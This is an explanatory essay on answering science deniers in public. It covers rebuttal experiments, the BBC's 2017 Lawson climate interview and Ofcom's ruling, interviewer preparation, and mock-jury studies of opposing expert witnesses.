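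A reply limited the damage but did not usually reverse it. In five of the six experiments, people generally came away less favourable than they had started, even after an advocate replied. Sander van der Linden, who worked on the gateway belief model, told Scientific American that rebuttal is an effective "second line of defense". He would rather teach people to recognise misleading arguments before they hear them.

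The climate experiment's results differed from the others. The denier made people's attitudes to climate action less favorable but had no detectable effect on what they intended to do, so a rebuttal had little damage to undo. Betsch attributes this to the participants being German undergraduates, a group in which climate denial is rare. That may be right, but the case for rebuttal still rests almost entirely on experiments about one imaginary vaccine.

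It is also unclear why rebuttal works. Technique rebuttal is supposed to work because people resist a trick once they recognize it. But the researchers tested whether rebuttals helped by making Miller seem less persuasive, making his arguments seem weaker or making people more alert to persuasion, and found no evidence for any of these explanations.

The third experiment also raises doubt about whether technique rebuttal works by itself. In the first two, Smith had ended his technique-only reply by comparing the risks of the disease and the vaccine. The researchers realised that this comparison was a fact about the topic, so for the third they replaced it with a statement that Miller's claims were "not tenable". The estimated effect on intentions fell from 0.47 to 0.11. The researchers suspected that Smith had sounded too dismissive, because participants thought worse of his character than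 those who read the other rebuttals did. But the earlier replies may have worked partly because they contained a fact. The drop could also be due to chance, since each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3. In the later American experiments, the researchers ended every rebuttal with a recommendation to have the vaccine. So besides pointing out bad arguments, every technique rebuttal that worked well included either the risk comparison or this recommendation.

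### The fear of making things worse

Some scientists avoid these discussions because they fear a *backfire effect*, which critics of consensus messages also feared. A few earlier studies had found that corrections could backfire, including corrections about vaccines among people who already doubted their safety. Schmid and Betsch found no sign of this effect, even among American conservatives or people with less confidence in vaccines.

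These groups benefited most from a rebuttal. When nobody answered Miller, attitudes and intentions fell by 13 or 14 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, among people with lower confidence in vaccines than among those with higher confidence. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the drop by about 12 to 15 points in the lower-confidence group and 5 to 7 in the other, although this difference was statistically clear only for intentions. The pattern was similar when comparing conservatives with liberals in the United States. Part of the reason is that a rebuttal can prevent more of a drop where the drop would otherwise be larger.

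But the groups were milder than their names suggest. The researchers divided participants at the median, which for conservatism was only 37.5 out of 100 among Americans in their samples, so their "conservatives" included people slightly to the left of the scale's midpoint. "Low confidence" in vaccines meant any score below 75 out of 100. The researchers treat these comparisons as only suggestive because they designed the experiments to detect the main effects.

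The results should reassure a scientist who worries that a calm answer will drive ordinary doubters further away. They provide much less evidence about committed opponents of vaccination. Schmid and colleagues said they chose not to recruit deniers for their later work because few of them are willing to change their minds.

### Adding scientists or warning the audience

A scientist can choose how to answer, but the broadcaster chooses the guests and decides what viewers hear before the programme. Schmid and colleagues tested both of the broadcaster's decisions in 2020, using the same imaginary disease and mock television discussions. Their three laboratory experiments had 887 participants, nearly all students.

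The first idea was *outnumbering*. Some participants saw three advocates for science and three deniers, while others saw five advocates and one denier. In the first two experiments, only one person on each side spoke. In the third, everyone spoke, but they divided the same arguments among themselves so that the larger side did not have more to say.

Outnumbering the denier did not reliably help in any of the experiments. The first hinted that the extra advocates helped if one of them answered the denier, but the two larger experiments did not confirm this. Inattention does not explain the result, since at least 80% of participants in the larger experiments remembered exactly how many people were on each side, and the result was the same when the researchers analysed only the attentive ones.

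Five advocates to one denier may not have been lopsided enough to have an effect, since that ratio amounts to 83% agreement. The script also gave all the advocates the same employer, so viewers may have counted them as one voice. Or viewers may treat the line-up as the producer's choice and learn little from it about the field. This last explanation would count against the theory that one guest per side misleads people by implying that experts are evenly split, because if that theory were right, changing the numbers should have had some effect. But the researchers did not report how much viewers thought experts agreed, so the extra advocates could have raised perceived consensus without changing anyone's mind about the vaccine.

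*Forewarning* was more successful. Before the discussion, half of the participants in the two larger experiments read a short, general explanation of false balance, while the others read about data protection. Unlike a weight-of-evidence statement, the explanation gave no figures on expert opinion, and it left people to decide whether the programme that followed was an example of false balance.

In the second experiment, the warning reduced the damage to attitudes, intentions and confidence in the vaccine. In the third, it helped with intentions and confidence, but its effect on attitudes was too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit was modest, with forewarning accounting for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how intentions changed that other factors did not explain, compared with 8% to 13% for a rebuttal. But the warning helped whether or not the advocate answered, so a broadcaster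 can use it even when the scientist performs badly or never gets a chance to speak.

Some participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted and answered accordingly. The researchers think this had little influence, and point out that real warnings would also come from an authority. A more important limitation is that the dissenter was always wrong, so the experiments did not test whether a warning that equal airtime does not mean equal evidence might also make people dismiss a dissenter who has a good case. Broadcasters would need to know how often that happens before adding the warning to every discussion.

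### Losing one's temper

Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, tested how hostility affects such discussions. They showed 3,226 American adults an invented social media conversation about vaccination or genetically modified food. When an advocate took part, each side posted two comments. In the hostile versions, the denier, the advocate or both added swear words, insults and capital letters to the same arguments.

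| Effect of the advocate's reply (standard deviations) | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Polite reply compared with no reply | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Hostile reply compared with no reply | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Polite reply compared with hostile reply | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Even a hostile rebuttal was much better than none. Politeness had only a small advantage, which was indistinguishable from zero for intentions. Deniers also lost little by being rude. Since outright insults did so little harm here, it is less likely that Smith's mildly dismissive closing line ruined his technique rebuttal in the earlier experiment.

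Rudeness made speakers look less competent, by 0.80 standard deviations for the advocate and 0.95 for the denier. Readers could evidently think less of someone and still be almost as persuaded. Over a career, though, a reputation for competence matters more than one argument, particularly for scientists who need the same audience to trust them again. The advocate in these experiments was an ordinary social media user, and Schmid and Werner note that people may expect better manners from a doctor or an official.

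Insults may do more harm by keeping scientists out of public discussions. Researchers who were personally attacked more often during the COVID-19 pandemic said the attacks had affected their willingness to speak in public. If scientists stay silent, deniers go unanswered, which was the worst outcome for audiences in nearly all of these experiments.

### A denier who answers back

The Erfurt experiments don't test Hotez's main objection, that he would always be one claim behind. In the radio discussions, Miller makes two arguments, Smith answers both, and Miller never responds. A real opponent could deny the answers, change the subject or make new claims.

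In the published scripts, Miller's demand for complete safety takes about 110 words in English, while the reply that combines both kinds of rebuttal takes about 165. At the same speaking speed, Miller could make three such claims in the time Smith needs to answer two. This problem did not arise in the experiments because Smith could take as long as he needed. A technique rebuttal may have an advantage in a real debate, since one explanation of the trick can cover several claims, but the experiments could not show this because the denier made only two arguments, each using a different trick.

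Schmid and Werner came closer to a real exchange by letting both sides speak twice. But they wrote all the comments in advance, so neither speaker could exploit the other's mistakes.

Most participants also read the discussions. Only the first radio experiment used sound, and the mock television programmes showed little more than who was present and who was speaking, so interruptions, hesitation and charm could hardly influence anyone. Smith was always well prepared. Miller was a stranger, whereas Kennedy was a presidential candidate with a devoted following. In a real interview, the host may also challenge the denier's claims or leave them unchallenged.

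The experiments also ensured that everyone assigned to receive Smith's answer received all of it. Real audiences often see only an extract chosen by one side, so a scientist can answer well for an hour and many people will see only the worst two minutes. After the doctor and YouTube presenter Mikhail Varshavski debated supporters of Kennedy's health movement on the web series *Surrounded*, a conservative news site headlined its account of one exchange *MAHA Supporter Destroys Famed Doctor Attacking RFK Jr. In Under 2 Minutes*.

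The main results are based on what participants said immediately afterwards about a vaccine that was not available to them. They do not show how long the effects last or whether the effects change vaccination rates.

### When refusing may be better

Schmid and Betsch recommend taking part in most cases, but not when refusing would lead the organisers to cancel the discussion. Cancelling is better because the audience usually comes away less convinced of the science even when an advocate answers the denier. They also accept that a scientist may have to stay away for personal safety or because the programme is not serious.

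The decision therefore depends on how likely a refusal is to stop the event, and on how many people will listen in each case. If *p* is the probability that refusing leads to cancellation, *N* the size of the audience and *D* the average damage per listener, refusing does less harm when

$$(1-p) \times N_{\text{refuse}} \times D_{\text{unanswered}} < N_{\text{accept}} \times D_{\text{answered}}$$

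Suppose that a denier lowers people's intention to vaccinate by 10 points if nobody answers and by 5 if a scientist does. If the audience is the same size whether or not the scientist takes part, the scientist should refuse only if refusing has more than a 50% chance of stopping the event. But if a famous scientist would double the audience, accepting does as much harm as refusing even when the event is certain to go ahead. The Erfurt experiments can help estimate the harm per listener, but not the chance that refusing stops the event or how many listeners the scientist would add. They also did not test a publicised refusal, so they cannot confirm or rule out The Daily Beast's claim that looking frightened does more harm than the debate would.

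Hotez's refusal to take part in a later event did not stop it. In December 2025, the US government's vaccine advisory committee discussed the childhood vaccine schedule. Kennedy, by then health secretary, had dismissed all the committee's previous members that June. According to CIDRAP's *Relatively calm afternoon ACIP session still cauldron of 'misinformation'*, the committee's secretary said that Hotez and Paul Offit, another prominent vaccine scientist, had declined invitations to speak. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who had worked with Kennedy on vaccine lawsuits, gave his presentation anyway.

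Cody Meissner, a paediatrician on the committee, called Siri's presentation "a terrible, terrible distortion of all the facts" and explained that a vaccination does not necessarily cause an illness that follows it. Siri replied that he would welcome debate and had already debated Offit online, Medical Economics (2025) reports. His law firm's account of the meeting, Siri & Glimstad's *Aaron Siri Presents at ACIP*, mentions that both scientists had turned down the invitation. The other side can thus use a scientist's refusal in its publicity, although a scientist who accepts gives the event publicity of a different kind.

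Hasan's worry about elevating cranks also has less force when the other speaker already holds high office. In September 2026, Kennedy, still health secretary, gave the keynote at a conference of an anti-vaccine group he once chaired, as PBS News' *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded* (2026) reports. He no longer needs a scientist beside him to appear important, so he has less to gain from one than he did in 2023.

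Rogan's invitation was unusual because Kennedy had already put his case to the podcast's audience. Refusing could not undo that, and accepting would have given Kennedy a second appearance and a lot of free publicity. Hotez was willing to return to the show and talk to Rogan alone, according to The Daily Beast. In a solo interview, he could have answered Kennedy in front of the same listeners without giving him time to make new claims. This format is also closer than a live debate to the Erfurt experiments, in which the denier spoke first and the scientist had the last word.

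## An interview found to lack challenge: the BBC and Nigel Lawson, 2017

In a solo interview, only the host can challenge the guest's claims. That suits a scientist who wants to answer an absent opponent, but it causes trouble when the guest rejects the science. On 10 August 2017, Justin Webb interviewed Nigel Lawson on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. Lawson was a former Conservative finance minister who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a group that casts doubt on human-caused climate change. He made two false statements about the climate, and Webb corrected neither. Britain's broadcasting regulator later found that the programme had broken its rule on accuracy in news.

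### What Lawson claimed and what Webb asked

Al Gore, the former American vice-president, was in London that day for the premiere of his second film about climate change. Webb interviewed him shortly after seven o'clock and Lawson shortly after half past eight. The regulator's decision, Ofcom (2018), includes a transcript of the Lawson interview. Webb introduced Lawson as a former chancellor and the foundation's chairman, but did not mention that most climate scientists disagree with him. He then asked about Gore's argument that solar power had become cheap enough to make sense whatever one thinks about emissions.

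Lawson answered by discussing costs and subsidies, then called Gore's interview "complete nonsense". Webb asked which part, and Lawson switched from economics to science. He claimed that extreme weather had not increased and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, accepted this. He then added that, according to official figures, the average world temperature had fallen slightly over the past ten years.

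| Lawson's claim | Webb's next move | Ofcom's finding |
|---|---|---|
| England has some of the world's highest energy costs | Put Gore's point that governments subsidise fossil fuels too | Duly accurate, as an arguable position |
| "We" tax fossil fuels and subsidise renewables | Asked which part of Gore's interview was nonsense | Duly accurate for Britain |
| Extreme weather has not increased, and the IPCC agrees | Repeated what Gore had told him about storms | Incorrect and not sufficiently challenged |
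| World temperature has fallen slightly in ten years | Called it "an argument on both sides" and returned to solar power | Incorrect and not sufficiently challenged |

Webb challenged Lawson on extreme weather, but only by citing Gore's opinion. Listeners heard one politician contradict another, and Lawson claimed the IPCC's support. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2017), the panel's latest report had found that many kinds of extreme weather had become more frequent since 1950, particularly extreme heat and heavy rain. Webb's reply on temperature was arguably worse than no reply, because he told listeners that a question already answered by measurements was open to debate.

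Gore, the guest closer to the science, had faced the tougher scientific question that morning. Webb pointed out that Gore would call it idiotic to cite one cold day as evidence against climate change, and asked whether Gore was going further than scientists would by citing individual storms as evidence for it. The challenge was reasonable, because Carbon Brief judged the evidence on extreme weather more nuanced than either man implied.

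### The BBC's ruling and Ofcom's

The BBC published an article about the criticism the same day. On the next morning's programme, BBC environment analyst Roger Harrabin and Peter Stott of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, went through some of the claims. Within a week, the foundation conceded that Lawson's temperature claim came from an "erroneous" chart (Johnston, 2017, *Nigel Lawson admits claim that global temperatures have fallen was false*).

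The BBC initially rejected the complaints. One complainant was Bob Ward, who works on climate policy at the London School of Economics. In *Ward letter to Steel 6 November 2017* (Ward, 2017), he quotes the BBC's explanation that listeners had heard a minority view on politics and economics that the American president shared. In October the BBC's complaints unit decided instead that Lawson's statements were "at the least, contestable" and that Webb should have challenged them, the BBC reported. Ward found the wording far too weak because the foundation had already admitted the temperature error. In January 2018 the BBC amended its finding to state that the claims were wrong.

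Two complainants were still dissatisfied and went to Ofcom, which considered two rules. Rule 5.1 requires news to have "due accuracy" and "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme. Under Rule 5.2, broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air, at a suitable time.

The BBC argued that it had invited Lawson to talk about economics and could not control what a guest said. It accepted that Webb should have challenged the two scientific claims, but warned that a "forensic examination" of every opinion would do listeners a disservice and restrict free speech.

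Ofcom agreed that the choice of guests was up to the BBC, and it accepted Lawson's economic claims. Harrabin had concluded that Gore was right about fossil fuel subsidies worldwide and Lawson was right about Britain. Carbon Brief was less generous to Lawson, noting that British households paid less for gas and electricity than most Europeans and that the North Sea oil and gas industry had received more from the taxpayer in 2016 than it paid in tax. The disagreement depends partly on which prices and tax rebates one counts, so Ofcom had good reason to leave it to debate.

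The scientific claims broke Rule 5.1. The introduction did not tell listeners that Lawson's views ran against the weight of scientific opinion, and nobody corrected him before the programme ended. *Today* runs until nine o'clock, so its producers had about twenty minutes after the interview to check a temperature record and have Webb read out the result. But Ofcom placed most weight on the team's lack of preparation. Lawson was well known for disputing climate science, and earlier guests had discussed it that morning, so the team should have expected him to bring it up and prepared Webb to respond.

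The BBC did not break Rule 5.2, although Ofcom was unhappy with the timing of the correction. Lawson had spoken just after 8:30, and the correction went out at 6:50 the next day, when many of the same people would not have been listening. A correction during the interview would have reached everyone who had just heard the claim. If half of Lawson's audience heard the later correction and it undid 60% of his effect on them, 70% of the total effect would remain.

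### Why earlier reforms did not prevent it

The BBC had been trying to fix this problem for six years. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published the *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science*, which contains an independent assessment by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought the BBC's science coverage was generally excellent, and researchers at Imperial College London found no significant factual errors in the samples they examined. But Jones criticised an "over-rigid" approach to impartiality that gave marginal opinions too much attention. In one report on the television news programme *Newsnight*, about an inquiry that had rejected a climate change denier's accusations, the denier spoke first, last and longest.

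The BBC Trust agreed with Jones that programmes should not give opinion the same weight as evidence. Managers promised online training and seminars with scientists. But in March 2014, Jones complained that BBC News was "sticking two fingers up" at its own management (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*).

A month earlier, Webb had interviewed Lawson on *Today* alongside Brian Hoskins, a leading climate scientist, after a winter of storms and floods. The BBC first defended that interview too. Its complaints unit later accepted that the item had given "an inaccurate and misleading impression of the evidence", Carbon Brief's *BBC upholds complaint over Today programme Nigel Lawson interview* reports. The programme had made Lawson's views appear equal to Hoskins's, and the introduction had not said that Lawson's was a minority position. The editor reminded producers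 how to cover climate science, and the BBC offered senior journalists more training. In a 2014 follow-up to the Jones review, the Trust told the BBC to reflect the weight of scientific agreement while reflecting critical views "appropriately", the BBC notes.

In 2017, the *Today* team knew about the BBC's 2014 ruling and deliberately did not pair Lawson with a scientist. This avoided making two guests appear equally authoritative, but it also removed the person best able to correct him. The team did not give the host the knowledge that the new format required. It also failed to describe Lawson's position as a minority one, although the ruling had called for this and it would have taken only a few seconds.

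In September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists a four-page guide and offered them an hour's training on climate change. *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018) reproduces the editorial policy. Under this policy, journalists do not need a "denier" to balance a report, just as they would not invite someone to dispute a football score. Deniers may appear occasionally if a "knowledgeable interviewer" challenges them. Sceptics have a clearer place in discussions about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. In both cases, the journalist must find out the guest's views beforehand and tell the audience whom the guest represents.

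The policy is better than a simple ban, but an hour's course cannot make every presenter knowledgeable. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins welcomed the guide but told Hickman that it could have defined false balance more explicitly. He also questioned its claim about warming becoming irreversible at 2°C. Ward had suggested that editors and presenters meet experts regularly. He considered the BBC's specialist science reporters excellent and thought the weak point was general news programmes.

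### Do such rules shut out legitimate dissent?

Several senior BBC journalists told Jones that they did not want special rules for science. Ceri Thomas, who edited *Today* at the time, said that journalists naturally want to challenge orthodoxy, and that a correct orthodoxy should be able to defeat its critics. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier BBC report on impartiality, thought that dissenters should be heard if they were intelligent and articulate, though not necessarily for equal time. He also pointed out that it is hard to know when a debate is over. The BBC Trust quoted Jones's remark that "the expert is sometimes wrong".

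Jones discussed an awkward example with Helen Boaden, then head of BBC News. News organisations had ignored Australian scientists who proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, when most doctors blamed stress. The Australians later won a Nobel Prize. Jones thought journalists should have given a hearing to the scientists but not to someone who blamed demons, though he admitted this was easy to say with hindsight. Boaden replied that even a belief in witchcraft could belong in a report, as it had in her coverage of HIV in Africa, because it influenced how people there understood the disease.

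This is a good argument against letting editors exclude everyone who disagrees with most scientists, but a much weaker one against asking dissenters for evidence. The Australians had research to show an interviewer, while Lawson had a chart that his own foundation disowned within days. Ofcom did not object to the BBC inviting Lawson. A good question can also help dissenters who are right, by letting them answer the strongest objection in front of the audience.

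Preparation does have drawbacks for dissenters. A presenter who studies only the majority's evidence may dismiss a good answer, and a busy producer may drop an unusual guest to avoid preparing for the interview. Both risks grow when experts are actually divided. Jones himself wanted climate sceptics to join policy debates. The BBC's comparison with a football score suits the question of whether the world has warmed, but it would be a poor guide to questions on which researchers still disagree.

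### What preparation would have required

Lawson's temperature claim shows how little work an effective challenge can take. The first step was to anticipate it. Lawson had disputed climate science on the same programme in 2014, and he had come to criticise the sequel to a film Gore had made about a decade earlier, so a producer could reasonably expect him to argue that the world had not warmed since the first film.

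The second step was to have the figures and their source to hand, which required only one line of notes for the presenter. The three hottest years on record were 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Science Feedback's *Lord Lawson falsely claims that global temperatures have declined over last decade* (2017). Carbon Brief had published a comparison of the main temperature records the month before, including those kept by the American agencies NASA and NOAA and by British researchers.

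Webb could then have said, "The main temperature records show warming over those ten years, and the last three years were the hottest ever measured. Whose figures show a decline?" This takes about fifteen seconds to say. It also follows the normal rules of interviewing, because it ends with a question that Lawson is free to answer.

The last step was to prepare for his reply:

- If he named his source, listeners would have learned that it was not official. According to Johnston, a right-wing think tank had produced the figures.
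- If he blamed the record heat of 2016 on El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, Webb could have said that 2016 was still the hottest year after researchers removed that effect.
- If he preferred satellite measurements, Webb could have pointed out that they showed warming too.
- If he said that ten years was too short a period to judge, Webb could have agreed and asked why he had brought it up.

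Even a presenter who knew none of this could have asked "Whose figures?", since that question requires no expertise.

Challenging Lawson on extreme weather would have needed more care. If Webb had simply replied that the IPCC disagreed, Lawson could have pointed to tropical storms, for which the evidence was more mixed. A presenter who knows only that scientists disagree with a guest can easily lose such an exchange despite being right. In a post reprinted in *BBC Defends Lord Lawson Climate Change Interview* (2017), the sceptic Paul Matthews objected that in the next day's correction the BBC had asked Stott about storms and Stott had talked about heatwaves. But Lawson had claimed that extreme weather in general had not increased, so Webb could have done better by asking whether he accepted the IPCC's findings on heat and heavy rain.

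### Does a challenge change what the audience believes?

No published experiment on the Lawson interview has measured how many listeners believed him or tested whether a better question would have helped. The closest evidence comes from studies of written news, fact-checks and political interviews.

*Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (Pingree, Brossard and McLeod, 2014) compared written news articles that only quoted both sides of a factual dispute with articles in which the journalist also worked out who was right. The second kind corrected readers' beliefs and made them think better of the reporting. But readers who cared little about the issue became less confident that they could find the truth in politics, perhaps because the article had shown them how much work it takes.

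Fact-checks can also work on video. The Center for Media Engagement, a research group, tested two styles of news video about vaccines. One presented the evidence, while the other took a more sympathetic approach and showed how someone discovered the truth. Such videos corrected false beliefs but did not make the news more credible, according to INMA's *Research*. Vague verdicts seem to have less effect. Wintersieck's *Real-time fact-checking can change people's opinion about a candidate* reports that fact-checks confirming a candidate's accuracy in a debate improved voters' opinions of the candidate, but a "half-true" rating made no difference.

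Being corrected can make people trust the journalist less. Stein and Meyersohn (2024) found that people trusted journalists who confirmed a claim more than those who debunked one. Participants wanted more evidence for a correction and were more likely to suspect an agenda behind it. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* reports that participants remained more distrustful even when the correction had changed their minds.

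This appears to conflict with the finding by Pingree and colleagues that settling a dispute improves readers' opinion of the news, but the two studies made different comparisons. Stein and Meyersohn compared correcting a claim with confirming it. An honest interviewer cannot confirm a false claim to seem more trustworthy, so the choice is whether to challenge it or let it pass, which is closer to what Pingree and colleagues compared.

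*The Correspondent, the Comic, and the Combatant* (2012) reports an experiment that used a professionally made political talk show to compare a conventional interviewer with a comedian and an aggressive host. The conventional style made the host and the programme more credible and did less damage to viewers' trust in the media.

An interviewer's aggression can even help the guest. Grady College's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* (2025) describes experiments by David Clementson and Wenqing Zhao in which an interviewer from a rival political camp accused a politician of deceptively dodging a question. The politician's supporters trusted the politician more afterwards. When a liberal Democrat appeared on the conservative channel Fox News, viewers from both parties found the politician more trustworthy the more hostile they thought the interviewer was.

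The politicians in these experiments faced an accusation of dishonesty, which is quite different from a question about a temperature record. The experiments are a reason to challenge a guest's claim rather than the guest's motives. They do not show that a calm, factual challenge would also win the guest sympathy, though it might do so among loyal supporters.

### How to test preparation directly

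There is little direct evidence that preparing an interviewer helps. The Erfurt experiments come closest, but they tested an advocate for science answering a denier, and audiences may react differently to a host who is supposed to be neutral. Ofcom judged that Webb should have been prepared because broadcasters have a duty to give listeners accurate news, a reason that applies whether or not preparation would have changed anyone's mind.

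An experimenter could record one interview with actors and edit it into four versions that differ in how the host responds to the guest's false claim. The host would move on, remark that there are arguments on both sides, give the correct figure with its source, or give the figure and then follow up on the guest's reply. Listeners randomly assigned to one version would rate the claim, the guest and the host straight afterwards and again a few weeks later. In a second set of recordings, the guest should be right and the host's objection wrong. Otherwise, the experimenter could not tell whether challenges make listeners more accurate or just more inclined to side with the host.

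Such a study would need to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

If a host's challenge worked about as well as a typical rebuttal in Erfurt (*d* = 0.3), each version would need about 175 people. Testing whether the follow-up question adds a further effect half that size (*d* = 0.15) would take about 700 people per version.

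That would show whether a prepared challenge works, but a separate test would be needed to show whether preparation leads presenters to make one. A broadcaster could give a briefing sheet to a randomly chosen half of its presenters before interviews on technical subjects. Independent experts who did not know which presenters had received the sheet would then count the false claims each presenter challenged and the true ones they challenged by mistake.

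### Long podcasts and the heads of AI companies

Lawson spoke for about five minutes. A podcast guest may talk for three hours, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did on Joe Rogan's show, and can make far more claims than any host could check in advance. Ofcom's accuracy rule covers news on the BBC and licensed British broadcasters, so it does not apply to most podcasts. On-screen warning labels are little use to people listening while they drive or cook. *Everything We Hear* (2024), a research plan with no results, therefore proposes experiments on warning sounds within podcasts.

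Length also has an advantage, because it gives the host time to ask follow-up questions. A host who wants the guest to return, or who has invested in the guest's company, may not ask them.

Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, interviewed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the *BG2* podcast in autumn 2025. He asked how a company with reported revenue of $13 billion could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on computing. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Gerstner had brought the right numbers, and owning shares had not stopped him from asking. But Altman gave no figure, so a prepared interviewer would next have asked how much revenue he meant and over what period.

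The period matters because a few days later Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it can be much higher than the year's actual revenue, so a guest and a host can quote very different numbers and both be right.

Claims about the dangers of AI are harder to check than claims about revenue or past temperatures, because nobody can measure the future. But guests also make claims about what other researchers believe, and a host can check those. If a chief executive says no serious researcher worries about human extinction, the host can cite the 2023 survey in which the median estimate of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. A guest who considers extinction nearly certain should have to explain why most of those researchers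 gave much lower figures. For arguments that no survey can settle, a host can collect the best objections in advance, as Greg Kestin did before the Harvard event on AI extinction risk.

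## Opposing expert witnesses in front of jurors

Courts have long relied on opposing experts and prepared questioners to expose weak evidence. When a trial depends on technical evidence, each side usually hires its own expert, and the other side's lawyer cross-examines that expert to try to reveal errors or bias. The lay jurors must decide whom to believe. Researchers can study this in a *mock trial*, in which volunteers act as jurors in an invented or re-enacted case.

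The US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. The justices expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the harm if a judge let some through by mistake. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing these safeguards and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

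Judges screened expert evidence poorly in an experiment with 111 of them. The quality of an expert's psychological test made no difference to whether the judges would admit it, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. Mock jurors were also less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed the judge had checked it. Audiences may likewise be less critical of a guest invited by a respected broadcaster.

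### Discernment and general scepticism

An opposing expert can make jurors more *discerning*, so that they rely less on flawed research but still accept sound research, or more *sceptical* in general, so that they rely less on both. The invented figures below show the share of jurors who accept the first expert's conclusion. Half of the studies are sound, and jurors judge correctly when they accept a sound study or reject a flawed one.

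| | Accept a sound study | Accept a flawed study | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Opposing expert makes jurors more discerning | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Opposing expert makes jurors more sceptical | 40% | 40% | 50% |

General scepticism can help or harm, depending on how much of the evidence is sound. If 80% of the studies were sound, the same scepticism would reduce the share of correct judgements from 56% to 44%. If only 20% were sound, it would raise the share from 44% to 56%.

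An experiment that includes only flawed evidence cannot show whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise flaws or makes them doubt expert testimony in general, because both would reduce acceptance of the evidence. In one mock trial with 155 participants, a defence expert persuaded people to discount invalid testimony about hair samples, while instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts. However, the participants might have discounted valid testimony too.

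In an experiment published in 2008, Levett and Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence, and varied how well designed the expert's research was. Some jurors read no reply, some read a standard reply from a prosecution expert, and some read a reply that addressed the research methods. If a reply helped jurors tell good research from bad, it should have hurt the defence mainly when the research was flawed.

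Instead, jurors who read either reply convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was sound or not. Even an expert who explained the methods did not help them tell good research from bad. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reports three further studies with different materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. In those studies too, a traditional opposing expert made jurors doubt all the experts.

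The explanation resembles the one for false balance in news reports. According to the Association for Psychological Science, hearing an opposing expert made jurors question whether scientists generally accepted the first expert's research, and they then doubted both experts. In the 2008 experiment, this doubt helped the prosecution because the defence had introduced the science.

Experts who criticise eyewitness evidence often make jurors more sceptical without helping them tell reliable eyewitnesses from unreliable ones. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a summary of 12 early studies in which an expert explained why eyewitnesses make mistakes. In ten of them, jurors became more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the studies could also show whether jurors had become better at making that distinction, and only two found that they had.

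Better explanations may help. In a 2015 experiment that Kovera reviews, an opposing expert did make jurors more discerning by using a visual demonstration to show how each flaw in the other expert's study undermined the conclusion. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) suggests teaching jurors about forensic science with a video instead of leaving this to a witness for one side.

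### What cross-examination can teach

Cross-examination has helped jurors notice that a study lacked a control group. It has helped much less with subtler flaws, such as a test that does not measure what it is supposed to.

In a 2019 experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera, 192 mock jurors heard about an intelligence test. In some versions, the expert had expected a particular result before giving the test, which could have biased the result. She admitted under cross-examination that this might make the test invalid, but jurors still did not judge the evidence more accurately. The researchers, quoted by Palo Alto University, said it was unclear what else a cross-examination could have included.

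A lawyer can also attack the expert personally, for instance by asking about the expert's fee. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, compared that approach with questions about the research. They assigned 192 students to 32 juries of six. Each jury heard a recorded trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals at work. One expert relied on a sound study of rats. The other relied on a study that had no control group, used unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed.

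The researchers varied which side had the sound study and kept the experts' credentials and fees similar. Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, pay and previous testimony. Half also heard questions about the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating for up to half an hour.

| Average credibility rating | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
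|---|---|---|
| **Questions about the experts only** | | |
| Expert with the sound study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Expert with the flawed study | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| **Questions about the flaws as well** | | |
| Expert with the sound study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Expert with the flawed study | 4.45 | 3.52 |

The last two rows show that jurors showed discernment during the discussion, when their trust in the sound expert rose and their trust in the flawed one fell. But jurors who had just heard the questions about the flaws rated the two experts almost the same.

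The verdicts are harder to interpret than the credibility ratings, so they are weaker evidence of discernment. Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation made jurors more accurate when they had heard about the flaws, but otherwise tended to make those who dislike effortful thinking less accurate. Yet the raw average on their accuracy scale rose by about 1.2 points out of 22 in both conditions. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the sound study, even though individual scores leaned clearly towards it.

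Jurors who favoured the right verdict were more persuasive when they mixed comments about the experts' credentials or pay with comments about the research. Credentials and pay did not show which study was better, but mentioning them may have won over jurors who did not follow the scientific argument.

### Experts appointed by the court

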